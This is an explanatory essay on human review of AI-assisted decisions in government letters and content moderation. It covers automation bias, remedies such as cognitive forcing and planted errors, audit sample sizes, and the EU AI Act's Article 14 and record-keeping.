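In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and a colleague gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Green has since made a similar point about people who review Gmail account bans. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that these reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, and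 adds that people may not be good at judging such bans anyway. If so, giving reviewers more time would solve only part of the problem.

### Who has to prove that review works

Green wants the agency to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

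The ministry with the heating grant would therefore have to run a trial in which officials spend forty seconds reviewing each draft and some drafts state false rules. If the officials missed most of the false rules, the ministry could slow the pace, limit the tool to simpler letters or stop using it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are less pessimistic. They call the research mixed, since operators did catch a system's errors in some studies and researchers now know more about what helps operators do so. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three overlap with the conditions for fair blame. Fitting intentions are a further requirement, because an official can have authority, information, time and competence and still care mainly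 about clearing her inbox.

This reply describes what good oversight requires, but a ministry would still have to show that it has met those requirements. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard but finds that the EU's AI Act rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and about what reviewers can know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a useful standard for a trial, by which oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, including harm that reviewers cause by overruling a correct suggestion.

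Green's proposal could hold new tools to a higher standard than the procedures they replace. Officials who wrote heating letters by hand also made mistakes, and probably nobody measured how many. A fair trial would test the old procedure the same way. A public vote on each version of a model would also be impractical when the vendor updates it every few months. The ministry could instead keep a fixed set of test letters and repeat the trial after each update.

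The proposal covers government agencies, not platforms. The nearest equivalent for companies is in the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards that the EFF recommends. Under these standards, companies should automate moderation only when they have sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process, but each company decides when its confidence is high enough.

### What experiments show about the remedies

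A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's suggestion has to notice any disagreement between the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They compared ordinary AI explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which participants had to decide first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it. As a group, these designs significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations alone.

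Participants liked the most effective designs least. These designs helped most among people who enjoy mental effort, so they may do little for a tired reviewer who doesn't. The order may also matter less for experts, since the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues benefited from AI in either order.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's score suits moderation, because a moderator can choose "threat" or "not a threat" in a second or two. An official answering letters would have to write her own reply first, and would then gain nothing from the AI's draft. The ministry could instead ask her to state only the most important fact, such as whether tenants qualify, before she opens the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this shorter version.

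Hiding the source of a label should stop a reviewer from favouring either the machine or the colleague. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) used this method on 1,615 claims from a white-supremacist forum. One person and an LLM independently labelled each claim for whether it deserved fact-checking. They disagreed on 754 claims, which a second person then judged, seeing both labels in random order without knowing their source. This judge chose the human's label 78 per cent of the time, the model's 18 per cent, and a third label in the remaining cases.

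The method needed 2,369 human judgements, less than half the 4,918 needed by a comparison procedure with three annotators and a judge. The final labels from the two procedures agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. However, both procedures used the same first annotator, which raises the agreement. Nobody rechecked the 861 claims on which that annotator and the model agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained in the final labels.

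The experiment does not show that blinding helped, because every judge was blinded. The model may have been wrong more often than the person. Blinding also makes little sense for a moderator who sees one suggestion and knows that software produced it. It would fit an appeal better, where the platform could show a new reviewer the model's label and the first moderator's label in random order.

*Making correction as easy as acceptance* means reviewers no longer save effort by agreeing. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected more when they did not have to enter the right value, but they also rejected more correct figures, and their accuracy did not improve. Whether easier correction reduces errors overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it cuts the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts from 60 to 50 per cent, but raises the share of right ones she overrides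 from 3 to 5 per cent. If the tool is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, errors after review fall from 20.1 to 18.5 per cent. If it is wrong in 1 per cent, they rise from about 3.6 to 5.5 per cent.

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the least reliable. Green cites studies in which explanations made people depend more on an algorithm. Beck and colleagues mention an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the suggestion was correct. Critical explanations might help, since participants in the experiment on consumer disputes responded to criticism of one side's case but not to reasons in favour of a side. So a drafting tool could list the points on which its letter might be wrong. A link to the current rule would probably help more, because the official can check the rule herself.

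Another method is for the software to *offer several answers when it is unsure*. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a model produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The software decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people who chose from the set were more accurate. The nurse's post might come with the set "threat, political metaphor", which at least shows the moderator that a second reading exists. But the guarantee is usually an average over all cases, so the set could contain the right answer 96 per cent of the time for English and 70 per cent for a language with few speakers. No person would see the cases where the only answer in the set was wrong.

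Finally, a reviewer may check more carefully if she expects to justify her decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The result supports holding reviewers accountable, but it is old and comes from a setting where everyone could eventually see which decision was right. It also suggests that managers should be careful about what they ask reviewers to justify, because an official who has to explain only why she sent fewer than 630 letters is accountable for her speed rather than her accuracy.

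### Planted errors and other proposals

An organisation can measure its reviewers' vigilance by planting known errors. Airports do this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage. In the ministry, software could slip one false draft into every hundred and stop it before it reached a tenant. An official who approves 630 letters a day would see about 30 planted errors in a five-day week. If she caught 18, her estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 78 per cent. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to 54 to 66 per cent.

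Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when a system is nearly always right. This is plausible for letters and posts but still needs testing. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as false rules rather than typos. The ministry should tell its officials that it plants errors, or they may come to see the exercise as a trap.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a gentler use of known errors, as practice for reviewers during training. It also recommends that reviewers' careers not suffer when they overrule the system, even where managers measure output. That seems sensible, and a ministry could test it by exempting one team's rejected drafts from the quota and comparing how many planted errors each team catches. Without such a test, there is little reason to rely on better training, since Sterz and colleagues, citing Green, note that neither training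 nor confidence scores have helped consistently.

Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion. This would catch the most obvious cases of clicking through without thought, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rejecting a suggestion at random now and then.

### How many cases to check

When reviewers check only a sample, the sample size they need depends on the organisation's aim: to find out whether any errors exist, or to measure how common they are.

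If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance of seeing no error in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the checker needs enough cases to push that number below 5 per cent. When 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, this takes 299 cases. Measuring a rate takes many more. For a margin of error *d* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the approximate number is:

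**n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²**

| Aim | True error rate | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one error | 5% | 59 |
| See at least one error | 1% | 299 |
| See at least one error | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Estimate the rate to within two points | 5% | 457 |
| Estimate the rate to within one point | 5% | 1,825 |
| Estimate the rate to within one point | 20% | 6,147 |

A sample of 299 decisions with no errors therefore supports the claim that fewer than about 1 per cent of all decisions are wrong, but not that none are. On a platform that makes a million decisions a day, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 mistakes a day.

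These numbers hold only if the people who check the sample recognise every error. If they catch only 60 per cent of errors, 299 cases give them an 83 per cent chance of finding one, and they would need 498 cases for a 95 per cent chance. Checkers should therefore work more slowly than the original reviewers and without seeing the AI's suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. At ten minutes per case, 1,825 cases would take one person about 38 working days. A large platform can easily spare that time, but a small council may not be able to.

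### Separate samples for politics and smaller languages

A sample large enough to measure a whole system's error rate can be far too small to measure the rate for one part of it. On the hypothetical platform from the discussion of error rates, 5 per cent of decisions concerned political posts in less common languages, and the model got 22 per cent of those wrong. A random sample of 1,825 decisions would include about 91 of them. If these were split evenly among ten languages, each would have about nine. An error rate estimated from nine posts could be off by more than 25 percentage points.

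The platform would need to check about 264 posts in each language, or 2,640 across all ten, to measure a rate of 22 per cent to within five points. A small language needs nearly as large a sample as a big one, because precision depends mostly on how many posts people check, not on how many exist. Companies have a commercial reason to resist checking this many posts in every language, since the cost per user is highest where they have the fewest users.

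The checkers must also know the language well. The EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which found inconsistencies and errors in labelled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. This was partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages and partly because the languages were changing. If a platform tests a model against such data, the model can score well by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

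Political speech needs its own sample even in English, because it is a small share of what people post and its meaning depends on recent events. Two people should judge each post independently, and the platform should report how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the alleged threats, an error rate reported to within one percentage point overstates how precisely errors can be measured.

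A sample of 1,825 decisions spread evenly over six months contains about ten a day. If the error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent for the last three days before an election, the sample would include 30 decisions from those days, with about three errors instead of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To notice such a rise, a platform has to draw a larger sample in the final weeks and check it while the campaign is still going on.

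### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), these people must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

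Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. A provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, training and pace. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. On that reading, the manager who allows forty seconds per letter would have to address the problem too, and could not leave it to the software company.

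Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by giving notice. They argue that the law demands measures that actually reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they want future technical standards to refer to the current state of research. A notice alone may achieve little, since pop-up warnings were ineffective in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

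This reading of the Act would be hard to enforce. One bad approval rarely proves automation bias, since the reviewer may have made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would need to examine many decisions or have an expert examine the conditions of review. Some cases, such as those involving a political metaphor, also have no agreed right answer. Providers may even have an incentive to encourage excessive corrections, because the Act includes a warning about relying on AI too much but none about relying on it too little. Applicants would then be harmed when reviewers overturned correct approvals.

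Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers few workflows in political communication and moderation because it applies only to high-risk systems. The annex that lists the relevant high-risk uses does not include content moderation. A platform's main duty to involve people is therefore still the disputed rule on complaints in the Digital Services Act.

The annex lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but it excludes tools whose output people do not see directly, such as those that organise a campaign's logistics. It would cover a chatbot that persuades voters, but probably not software that shows a campaign's strategists which claims are spreading, although that software may shape everything the campaign says.

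The Act's list includes software that public bodies use to assess whether a tenant is eligible for a public benefit, but probably not software that drafts a letter explaining the rules, even though the heating letter cost its reader as much as a wrong assessment would have. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, which may exempt some government monitoring.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, organisations can adopt the Act's ideas about oversight voluntarily, and a forum examining an AI-assisted decision will depend on whatever records the organisation has chosen to keep.

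### A record of one decision

A useful record lets an outsider reconstruct what happened without relying on anyone's memory. For the nurse's post, it might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What a forum can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Threat model 4.2, in use since 1 October | Did an update introduce the error? |
| Input | The post, without the news about the ward | Did the model have the necessary context? |
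| Suggestion | "Threat", score 0.71 | What did the reviewer have to agree or disagree with? |
| Threshold | Human review from 0.30 to 0.95, set by the head of election policy on 12 October | Who chose this treatment, and on what evidence? |
| Reviewer | Code 4417, election team | Did this person have the right training and language? |
| Time spent | 22 seconds | Was a proper check possible? |
| Edits | None; suggestion accepted | What did the person change? |
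| Reason | "Direct threat to a minister" | Did the reviewer consider another meaning? |

The organisation should keep both the draft and the sent version of a letter, so that an investigator can see every edit. It should also record what was on the approver's screen. The chief of staff who approved the letter to Ruth Carey saw only a clean copy, so a log that recorded only that she had reviewed the letter would be misleading.

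The record has to store the model's suggestion, because running the model again may give a different one. Ocampo and colleagues ran each model three times on the same claims, with a setting that allows some randomness. In the least consistent case, a model gave the same label all three times for only 71 per cent of claims. An investigator who reran the ministry's tool might get a correct letter and wrongly conclude that the official had introduced the error.

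Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs that reviewers are not paying attention. A team average of four seconds for a two-page letter would be strong evidence that nobody reads the letters. Four seconds on a single decision would be much weaker evidence, because a moderator may need only that long to judge the twentieth copy of a slogan.

An organisation should keep its records until the time for challenges has passed. Users in the EU have at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, and a dispute body may then need several more, so a platform that deletes its records after three months destroys the evidence before some cases begin. But the recorded input may contain a constituent's medical history or a user's political opinions, so the organisation should restrict who can open the records and delete them once challenges are no longer possible.

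### When the record becomes surveillance

A log of every click is also useful for managing low-paid staff. A contractor could rank moderators by seconds per post and dismiss the slowest, or treat frequent disagreement with the model as a sign of poor work. Moderators would then learn to agree quickly, so a log meant to reveal automation bias would increase it. The resulting short review times and few overrides would look reassuring.

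Such a log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. It may hold thousands of entries about a reviewer but only one about the manager who set the threshold. After a public failure, investigators will find it easiest to examine the person whose actions were recorded most fully, which is how a moral crumple zone develops. The organisation should therefore document decisions about thresholds, quotas and model updates, including who objected to them, at least as fully as individual reviews.

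Some restrictions on access would protect reviewers while keeping the record useful. The organisation could replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside the reviewers' line of management, who would reveal a name only for a specific investigation. Managers could see times and override rates only for whole teams. Reviewers should be able to read their own records and add context, such as that they had asked for more time. These are proposals, and codes would give little protection in a team of three, where everyone can guess who is who.

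A moderator who sees 960 posts a day and spends 15 seconds explaining each decision would spend four hours of an eight-hour day writing reasons. Asking for reasons only when she overrules the model would save time, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. A fairer method is to ask for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and rejections, after she has decided. At one post in 20, she would write 48 reasons a day, which would take 12 minutes. She would still decide every case knowing that she might have to explain it, though nobody appears to have tested whether a one-in-20 chance is enough to keep moderators careful.

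The AI Act may protect the moderator as an employee more than it protects the users whose posts she judges. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a platform used AI to score how attentively its moderators review posts, the rules on human oversight would apply to that scoring system, but still not to the model that flagged the nurse.
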